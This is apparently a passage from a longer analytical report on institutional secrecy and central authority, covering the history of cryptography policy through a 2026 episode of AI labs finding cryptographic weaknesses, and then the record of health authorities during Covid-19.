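A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper without the key has to try every possible one, unless the cipher has a mathematical weakness. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the work. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), designed by IBM, for civilian use. A Senate committee later found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a short key of 56 bits was enough. Critics immediately said that a rich government could build a machine to try every key, and in 1998 campaigners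 built one for under $250,000. But *When silicon got serious about security* (Zaaiman, 2026) recounts that the designers had also quietly protected DES against a method of attack that academics published only around 1990. The secret design process had strengthened the cipher in one way and weakened it in another, and outsiders could not check either.

Academics soon ended the government's near-monopoly on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. The next year three researchers at MIT invented RSA, in which each user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that RSA's security depends on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot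 easily work out which primes produced a given result.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society sponsoring a conference on cryptography and warned that presenting papers there could break the arms export rules. The agency said that Meyer had acted alone. Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for a cipher by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and one for a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Under a 1951 law, anyone who disclosed such an invention risked two years in prison. The inventors went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

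The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought a truce. In 1981 a committee of the American Council on Education, a universities' association, proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but could not order them, so the arrangement depended on everyone's goodwill. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on new ciphers, and the company decided not to publish it. Someone with a copy passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

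Even if American academics had obeyed the government completely, it might not have gained much time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered the essentials of both RSA and the Diffie-Hellman method between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. Outsiders found RSA again within about four years of GCHQ's discovery, and British companies had no head start because GCHQ had not told them.

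### Export limits and the Clipper chip

In the 1990s the government turned to limiting key length. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could easily get permission to export certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. American software companies had to sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, while foreign competitors had no such limit. The government also spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet. It dropped the case in 1996 without filing charges.

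Court rulings that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment helped end the controls, but pressure from software companies losing foreign sales mattered at least as much. Zaaiman attributes the end of the controls to the rulings, but an appeals court withdrew the most important one to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, was an attempt to allow strong encryption while keeping police access. It had an 80-bit key, far beyond the reach of any computer of the time. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. It worked as follows:

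1. At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury.
2. When two people began a secure call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. Each chip sent a short packet of data ahead of the conversation. It contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, and the chip's serial number. A further key, common to all Clipper chips, locked the whole packet.
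4. Police with a court order recorded the call, opened the packet with the common key and read the serial number.
5. They sent the number to both agencies and received the two parts. Together, these unlocked the temporary key and then the conversation.

Each agency could veto the other, but both answered to the president, which made them much less independent than the arrangement suggested. Each telephone's key was permanent, so police who obtained it for one lawful wiretap could decrypt any call from that telephone, past or future, unless they destroyed the key as the rules required. The two collections of key parts would also have been a very attractive target for foreign spies.

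In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the feature of the Clipper chip that was meant to guarantee police access. Few people had wanted the chip already. Criminals could avoid it, foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose encryption key the US government held, and the government was the main buyer. The project had ended by 1996. In 1997 eleven cryptographers, including Blaze, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that any system with built-in access would be more expensive and less secure than one without it.

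### Investigations that encryption blocked

The police based their complaints on real cases. In 2015 somebody shot and killed Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her door in Louisiana. She kept a diary on her iPhone, but investigators could not unlock the phone even with a warrant, and the murder went unsolved for years. The same year two gunmen attacked an event in Garland, Texas. The FBI's director, James Comey, later said that one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the bureau could not read any of the messages.

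It is much less clear how often this happens. The FBI said that in 2017 it had been unable to open 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search, then admitted that its counting method was wrong. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators also have alternatives, such as a suspect's call records, backups, informants and commercial tools for breaking into phones. The FBI used such a tool in 2016 to open the iPhone of one of the killers in San Bernardino, California, after demanding that Apple write software to unlock it.

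Governments still seek access to encrypted data. Britain ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of its customers' online backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest protection from British users, according to a TechRadar article on SoylentNews. The British government's reviewer of terrorism laws warned that the country's security legislation was so broad that it could treat developers of encrypted messaging apps as engaged in "hostile activity". Britain's order removed a protection from law-abiding customers but did not stop criminals from using encryption, since they can choose other software.

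### Weak keys that outlived the policy

The export limits were still causing trouble in 2015. Many web servers had kept the weak settings once needed to connect to foreign browsers, even after the rules changed. Researchers found that an attacker sitting between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request to ask for a weak "export-grade" RSA key of 512 bits. The server would send the key, flawed browsers would accept it, and the attacker could work out its prime factors for about $100 of rented computing. The victim would see an apparently secure connection.

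At first more than a third of the web servers whose certificates browsers trusted would supply such keys, including the NSA's own site. A few months later another team found a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method, and about 8% of the top million secure websites were vulnerable to it. Most of these servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do about a week of calculation once and then break individual connections in minutes. A single rule had given many servers the same weakness, which remained 15 years after the rule stopped serving any purpose. Nobody has documented large thefts using either attack, and the main known consequence was the work of repairing browsers and servers.

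Outsiders can also take over a backdoor. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had designed, and reports in 2013 based on documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had put a weakness in it. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls. In 2015 it emerged that intruders had changed one number in Juniper's version in 2012, which let them decrypt traffic passing through it.

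### The flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA also looks for flaws in ordinary software and sometimes keeps them secret to use for spying. It built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit one such flaw, in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers, and reportedly used the tool for more than five years. When the NSA learned that somebody had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

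On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and the British health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses run as high as $4 billion. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread using EternalBlue and other methods, and destroyed data at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

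The NSA was not solely to blame. Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many organizations had not installed it. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first found it, those organizations would have had years to install a patch.

The US government decides whether to disclose software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Representatives of spy agencies, police and civilian departments weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public, and the default is to tell the manufacturer. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed. The government published the rules in November 2017, after the two attacks. The percentage is a poor measure of the danger because a single flaw can do great damage, as EternalBlue did, and because the rules allow exceptions for flaws that a supplier sells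 to the government on condition of secrecy.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how quickly someone else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stock after a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using flaws reported to manufacturers, put the figure at 15% to 20%. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw would be about 25% at 5.7% a year and 56% at 15% a year. These estimates exclude theft, which is how EternalBlue got out.

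### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could tap them. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, had broken into the systems that companies use for these wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. China may have learned from it which of its agents the Americans were watching.

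Officials said the hackers had entered at least nine American telephone and internet companies. They took records of calls and messages involving more than a million people, mostly in the Washington area, and targeted the telephones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's campaign. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries. No reliable total of the cost exists. The required wiretap systems made the damage worse by putting a list of surveillance targets within the hackers' reach, but much of the spying did not need those systems. The group entered through old flaws in network equipment, and companies already keep call records for billing.

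In December 2024 American officials advised people at risk to use end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can unlock, although the government's own police had objected to such encryption for years. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also issued guidance on secure communications, while Britain did not, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Withholds Communications Guidance, Raising Fears Amid £210m Cybersecurity Push* (2026).

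### What the AI companies found in 2026

Finding a new weakness in a major cipher usually took a specialist years of work until AI recently shortened the process. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government, in private talks that began in the summer, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie most post-quantum cryptography. This cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and the older methods of agreeing on keys.

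After Anthropic showed its results to outside cryptographers on 16 November, exaggerated rumours spread online that AI had broken RSA. One businessman who had received a briefing posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and others unscrambled it within a day, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. More than 20 cryptographers formed a review group over a weekend. They found that the new attack needed a quantum computer and was far too slow to threaten the post-quantum standards NIST had adopted. They recommended that everybody continue moving to those standards, preferably combining them with another method in case one fails.

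The more serious discoveries were still secret. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems already in use. It did not identify the weakness. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred the likely weakness the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The agency had asked operators to list any elliptic curves they used other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and had not treated RSA as a problem.

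Elliptic curves let a user turn a secret number into a public one by a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. With a 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, far beyond any existing computer. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, though this remains an inference. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, who saw no sign that the browser makers believed P-256 had a practical break. According to the same article, just over half of the website certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key.

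Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and that it had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They had told the government promptly, saw no immediate threat to the public and would not publish their methods. Both companies also brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

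### The request to pause

The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause such research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to the New York Times account in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). VandeHei reports that officials feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing.

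The request resembles the voluntary review of 1981, except that the NSA now has to persuade only a few companies. A pause could leave fewer people who know a dangerous method and fewer files for a spy to copy, which has some value given how EternalBlue leaked. But a company that paused its search would not learn which other systems are weak.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for discretion but not for a pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls careful disclosure essential when defenders need time to make repairs. But people trust ciphers because experts have attacked them openly for decades, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has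 an interest in the field's growth. Still, the British discovery of RSA in the 1970s supports her view, as do the weaknesses that two rival companies found within months.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a secret way of breaking P-256 would be very useful to its eavesdroppers. So far it has handled this better than it handled EternalBlue. VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. But if the companies could talk only to the NSA, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was passing on every warning. The cryptographers' review group has asked the companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. That information would provide an independent check.

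### When secrecy helps

Keeping a flaw secret is useful if defenders remove it before anyone else finds it. The table shows the chance that somebody else finds the flaw first, for three rates of rediscovery and three waiting periods. The 5.7% and 15% rates come from the studies of software flaws, and 50% is a guess at what might happen once several laboratories have AI that can do this work.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | 102 days | 4 years | 9 years |
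|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2% | 21% | 41% |
| 15% | 4% | 48% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 94% | 99.8% |

Google chose a period close to the shortest. On 3 December it announced that Chrome would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an issuer's P-256 key from 15 March 2027, 102 days later. Britain's deadlines are near the other two periods, with the most urgent changes due by the start of 2031 and the rest by 2035. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, thinks this timetable is enough to manage the risk and says that 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. His confidence is reasonable if the lowest rate in the table is right, but hard to defend if the highest is. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the United States has moved its federal deadline from 2035 to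 2030.

Keeping a flaw secret without a deadline for disclosure only leaves it unfixed. The NSA set no date for disclosing the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so the risk of theft or rediscovery kept growing while Windows users had no reason to protect themselves. Secrecy without a deadline makes sense only when no repair or replacement exists, because it gives researchers time to invent one, but replacements for elliptic curves already exist.

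It also matters which facts stay secret, because an attacker needs to know how an attack works, while a defender mainly needs to know what to replace. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* shows the problem with withholding both. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had to plan its changes without knowing the details, and assumed that well-funded governments might be able to break at least one widely used system. Naming the affected systems would have spared defenders the guesswork, though it would also have told attackers where to look. But the NSA's advice gave experts a strong hint about the target anyway, and people without that expertise still had to guess.

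Replacing a cipher cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. Mozilla reports that Firefox uses post-quantum protection for 52% of its secure connections, but anyone holding older recordings will be able to read them once they obtain a practical attack. Keeping the attack method secret can delay that, perhaps until the contents no longer matter.

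Other systems will take much longer to change than web browsers. The NSA has warned that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the 19 master keys American telephone companies use to verify caller ID are on the P-256 curve, as are 21 of the 24 master keys for digital driver's licences. The caller-ID keys are valid until 2035 or later. Under a plan that predates the warning, the internet's central address directory is due to get its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

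## Covid-19: what central health authorities got wrong and right

WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The health authorities that fought it had power because they decided what to tell the public, which tests laboratories could use, and which research, drugs and vaccines received public money. Unlike the institutions that keep warheads or anthrax, they mostly held nothing dangerous themselves.

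In *d/acc* (2025), an update on his plan for decentralized defence, Vitalik Buterin uses the pandemic to argue that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives three examples: governments paid for gain-of-function research that may have started the pandemic, WHO failed for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that could last for decades. The dispute over airborne spread is the best documented of these.

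### The dispute over airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 WHO told the public in *FACT CHECK* (2020) that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. It advised people to stay a metre apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. The same day Donald Milton, an expert on how viruses spread, called WHO irresponsible for saying the virus was not airborne, according to Michigan Public's *WHO Reviews 'Current' Evidence On Coronavirus Transmission Through Air* (2020).

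WHO gave its reasons a day later in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne spread. In a laboratory experiment, the virus had survived for three hours in an aerosol, a cloud of particles fine enough to float, but WHO discounted this because a machine had made the aerosol. WHO acknowledged that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart advised stronger precautions for staff caring for any Covid patient.

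In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries asked health authorities to recognize airborne spread (QUT, *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril*, 2020). Milton and Morawska wrote on their behalf in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) that people exhale the virus in droplets small enough to float well beyond two metres. Benedetta Allegranzi, who led WHO's infection control work, replied that the evidence was emerging but "not definitive" (KPBS, 2020).

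Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, traced how WHO's position then changed.

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | Covid-19 is not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| November 2020 | People should ventilate rooms, with no explanation of why |
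| 30 April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important, without the word "airborne" |
| 23 December 2021 | One web page describes airborne spread at short and long range |

WHO therefore took 13 months to accept that Covid-19 spreads through the air and 21 months to call it "airborne", so Buterin's "for years" is only a slight exaggeration. The CDC did little better. It posted a statement accepting airborne spread in September 2020, removed it three days later, and did not clearly describe inhaled aerosols as an important route of infection until May 2021.

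WHO and four other public health agencies, including the CDC, agreed on new terms in WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). "Airborne transmission" now means breathing in infectious particles at any distance, while "direct deposition" means particles landing on the eyes, nose or mouth. The agencies dropped the fixed size cutoff between droplets and aerosols. Milton, Morawska and Linsey Marr, all critics of WHO in 2020, sat on the consultation group. But WHO said it would need more research before changing its infection control advice.

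### How the five-micron rule arose

WHO's March 2020 brief classed particles wider than 5 to 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets and treated only those under 5 microns as able to stay airborne. But a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air. A 100-micron particle lands in around five seconds, about 400 times faster, because falling speed rises roughly with the square of the diameter. The engineer William Wells had put the boundary between the two near 100 microns in 1934.

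In *How did we get here* (2021), Randall, Ewing and colleagues searched old papers for the origin of the lower figure. Studies of workplace dust in the 1930s and 1940s had found that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs. That matters for tuberculosis, which has to infect the deep lung. In 1962 tuberculosis became the first important disease that modern experts accepted as airborne. Later writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. The mistake mattered for Covid because the virus can also infect the nose and throat, where larger particles land.

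Specialists also demanded much stronger proof for spread through the air than for spread by droplets. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded his profession that nearly all infection came from contact, partly to defeat the old belief that bad air caused disease. After that, experts assumed that a new respiratory disease spread by droplets unless someone proved otherwise. When people near a patient fell ill most often, they took this as evidence of droplets, although exhaled aerosol is also most concentrated near the patient. A review WHO commissioned in 2020 counted only live virus recovered from air as evidence of airborne spread. Jimenez and colleagues point out that nobody had met this standard even for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which experts already accepted as airborne.

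The people judging the evidence had similar backgrounds. WHO's infection control committee included several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission, according to Randall and colleagues. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes most of WHO's advisers as hospital clinicians who made little use of evidence about how particles move. Adding more advisers from the same profession would have done little to prevent errors.

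Jimenez and colleagues suggest that health bodies were also reluctant to admit the mistake because they feared the cost of better masks for staff and better ventilation, and because some officials wanted to save face after calling the airborne theory misinformation. Several of these researchers had argued with WHO for two years, so their account of its motives comes from one side of the dispute. In March 2020 the evidence was incomplete and masks for hospital staff were scarce. WHO could have said that it did not know whether the virus was airborne, and that hospitals needed the best masks most.

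### What the mistake changed

Until June 2020 WHO advised healthy people to wear masks only when caring for someone who might be infected. The droplet theory made this seem reasonable, because it implied that people two metres apart would not infect each other. It also gave people little reason to open windows or move activities outdoors. Schools and other institutions spent billions of dollars on plastic screens, which may have increased transmission in some rooms. In 2026 Britain's official Covid inquiry found that early infection control in hospitals had been flawed because it relied on the same theory, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026).

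Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths the error caused. Distancing also works against aerosols, so some of the advice was right even though the reasoning behind it was wrong, and governments that favoured ventilation early differed in other ways too.

Britain, Canada and Australia gave hospitals advice similar to WHO's, so the error was correlated and their staff faced the same risk at once. Governments that judged for themselves sometimes did better. In March 2020 Japan's advisers studied clusters of cases and began telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. They noticed this pattern without first settling the argument about particle sizes. This part of Buterin's case is strong, although WHO could not force any government to follow its advice.

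### Testing in the United States and South Korea

In the United States, the central agencies could stop others from acting. On 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a Covid test that the CDC had designed, and the CDC sent kits to state laboratories. Within days many of the laboratories found that the kits gave positive results for samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later blamed contamination for one faulty component and a design flaw for another.

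University and hospital laboratories could have filled the gap. The FDA normally let certified laboratories use tests they had developed themselves, but once the government declared an emergency, it required them to apply for authorization first. This left the country dependent on the CDC's kit, with no backup if it failed. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February, about 24 days after the kits went out. If infections double every four days, an unchecked outbreak grows 64-fold in 24 days. Testing alone would not have stopped the spread, but health officials needed it to know where the virus was.

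Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Washington in Seattle, was helping to run a flu study that had already collected thousands of nasal swabs. She asked officials for permission to test them for the coronavirus. They refused because her laboratory wasn't certified to diagnose patients and the participants had agreed only to flu research. On 25 February her team began testing anyway, and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. Genetic comparison suggested that the virus had been spreading locally for weeks. Later work cast doubt on the first theory about which traveller had brought it, but not on the finding that it had spread undetected.

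The rules Chu's team broke exist for good reasons, since a false result can harm a patient and people should control how researchers use their samples. But officials applied the rules as if delay did no harm.

South Korea found its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. Its health officials met test makers a week later and promised rapid review under emergency powers that parliament had created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. They approved the first company's test on 4 February. By the end of the month the country had tested tens of thousands of people, while the CDC's published count was below 500. South Korea's health agency set the standard and checked the products, but several companies made them, so a fault in one kit could not stop testing across the country.

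Removing central review altogether worked badly. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell blood tests for Covid antibodies without prior authorization. More than a hundred products reached the market, many of them inaccurate, and in May the agency restored the requirement.

### Research on enhanced pathogens

Buterin's claim about the pandemic's origin concerns experiments that make germs more dangerous. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could show which natural strains to watch. Critics replied that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the research was supposed to prevent.

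In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. The pause allowed exemptions and ended in December 2017. After that, a panel at the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. The panel saw only a handful of projects in its first five years, partly because the agencies that wanted to fund the research chose which proposals to send. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticized the health department for not clearly defining which projects needed review.

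US oversight of foreign research was also poor. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses, and about $600,000 of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those given the original. NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report this result promptly, and that the viruses used were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have become it. In January 2025, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

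On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding at home until the White House wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The deadline passed in September without one, so laboratories entered 2026 under a pause whose limits each agency had to interpret. The order also told officials to plan for research done without federal money, but a president's control over grants does not extend to private laboratories. Researchers can also move abroad, so a national authority can only partly reduce this danger.

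### Where the virus came from

The origin of the pandemic is unresolved. Many scientists think that an infected animal passed the virus to people, probably at or near a market in Wuhan where many early patients had worked or shopped. Others think that it escaped from a laboratory or infected a researcher who was collecting samples in the field. No one has found an infected animal that explains the first cases, or a laboratory record of the virus from before the outbreak.

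In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisory group reported that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin for the virus but that every hypothesis remained open. China had not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory safety records the group had asked for. US intelligence agencies disagree with one another. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The Department of Energy had already reached the same view with low confidence, and the FBI with moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council had leaned towards an animal origin, also with low confidence. Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately put the chance of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020, according to German press reports in 2025.

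Buterin wrote only that research "may have been the source", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Even proof of a laboratory accident would not clearly favour decentralization. It would show that governments had paid for something terrible, but they had also let many laboratories make their own decisions about risky work, with no international body able to inspect them, which is an argument for stricter control.

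### Compulsion and the backlash

The evidence on Buterin's third example is mixed. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer of Oxford University found that requiring Covid certificates to enter places such as restaurants raised vaccination in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, but not in Germany or Denmark. In a 2024 comparison of American states, Rains and Richards found that mandates had not detectably raised Covid vaccination. States with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned them.

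The share of American kindergartners fully vaccinated against measles fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. Resentment of mandates may be one cause, but missed appointments, false claims about vaccines and party politics also contributed, and no one has convincingly separated their effects.

Stay-at-home orders probably saved lives when hospitals were filling up. In 2025, Britain's Covid inquiry cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. It also thought that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary. In its 2026 report, the inquiry added that the slogan telling people to stay home and protect the health service may have kept some heart attack patients away from hospital.

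Alexis Sémanne, in Cosmos + Taxis (2025), criticizes France's national rules using the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Hayek's argument fits the dispute over airborne transmission well, since people outside WHO's committees had the relevant knowledge. Sémanne concedes that relying on unplanned cooperation is harder in a pandemic. His case is theoretical and does not show that fewer people would have died in France under local rules.

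### RECOVERY and the vaccine contracts

Britain's central health service also produced one of the pandemic's clearest successes. In March 2020 Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University started RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. The paperwork was short enough for exhausted staff to complete, and the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients instead of giving them unproven drugs outside the trial. By June more than 11,500 patients had joined at over 175 hospitals.

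One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. WHO had advised against giving steroids routinely to Covid patients outside trials, because they had seemed to harm patients with some other viral infections. The trial gave dexamethasone to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care.

| Patients when they joined | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
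|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving no oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators who received it. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. NHS England estimated in March 2021 that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide.

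Detecting this result took a large trial. Across all patients, the death rate fell from 25.7% to 22.9%, and a trial needs roughly 7,000 people to detect a gap that small reliably. In a trial with 75 patients on each side, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by about seven percentage points. Most countries ran many small studies. FDA officials examined 2,895 groups of patients in Covid drug trials and found that only about 5% belonged to randomized trials large enough to give a useful answer. Central organization helped here because RECOVERY's leaders pooled patients to test an official belief, whereas WHO had defended its belief about airborne spread.

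Developing Covid-19 vaccines took both scientists willing to act independently and central funding. Chinese officials had the virus's genetic sequence in early January 2020 but did not publish it. On 11 January, Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University in Shanghai let a colleague post the sequence online without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after the sequence appeared.

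Companies normally wait for trial results before building factories. The US government removed much of the risk of building earlier by signing contracts with six manufacturers in 2020, worth more than $10 billion in total. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine won authorization, and paid Moderna for development as well. If each of the six had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 91%. That chance rises with the number of developers, just as the chance of at least one release rises with the number of holders of a dangerous germ. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Zhang's sequence appeared.

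Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues later put the figure at about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower figure is a very large return on the money spent. But rich countries' buying power also let them get doses first. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion.

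### Local rules and untested remedies

In the spring of 2020 American states bid against one another for masks and ventilators, which raised prices without creating more supplies. State and local rules also conflicted, and in July Georgia's governor sued Atlanta over its mask requirement. In August hundreds of thousands of people attended a motorcycle rally in Sturgis, South Dakota, which had few restrictions. Neighbouring Minnesota traced 86 infections to the event, 35 of them in people who had not gone. South Dakota's choice had affected people in Minnesota, as Bostrom and his co-authors would expect when each government can act alone.

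People who judged remedies for themselves did worse than the central health authorities. In Iran, more than 700 people died from drinking methanol, many because of a rumour that alcohol protected against the virus. In the United States, weekly prescriptions for ivermectin, a drug for parasites, rose from about 3,600 before the pandemic to 88,000 in August 2021. Large trials later found that it had no meaningful benefit for Covid patients.

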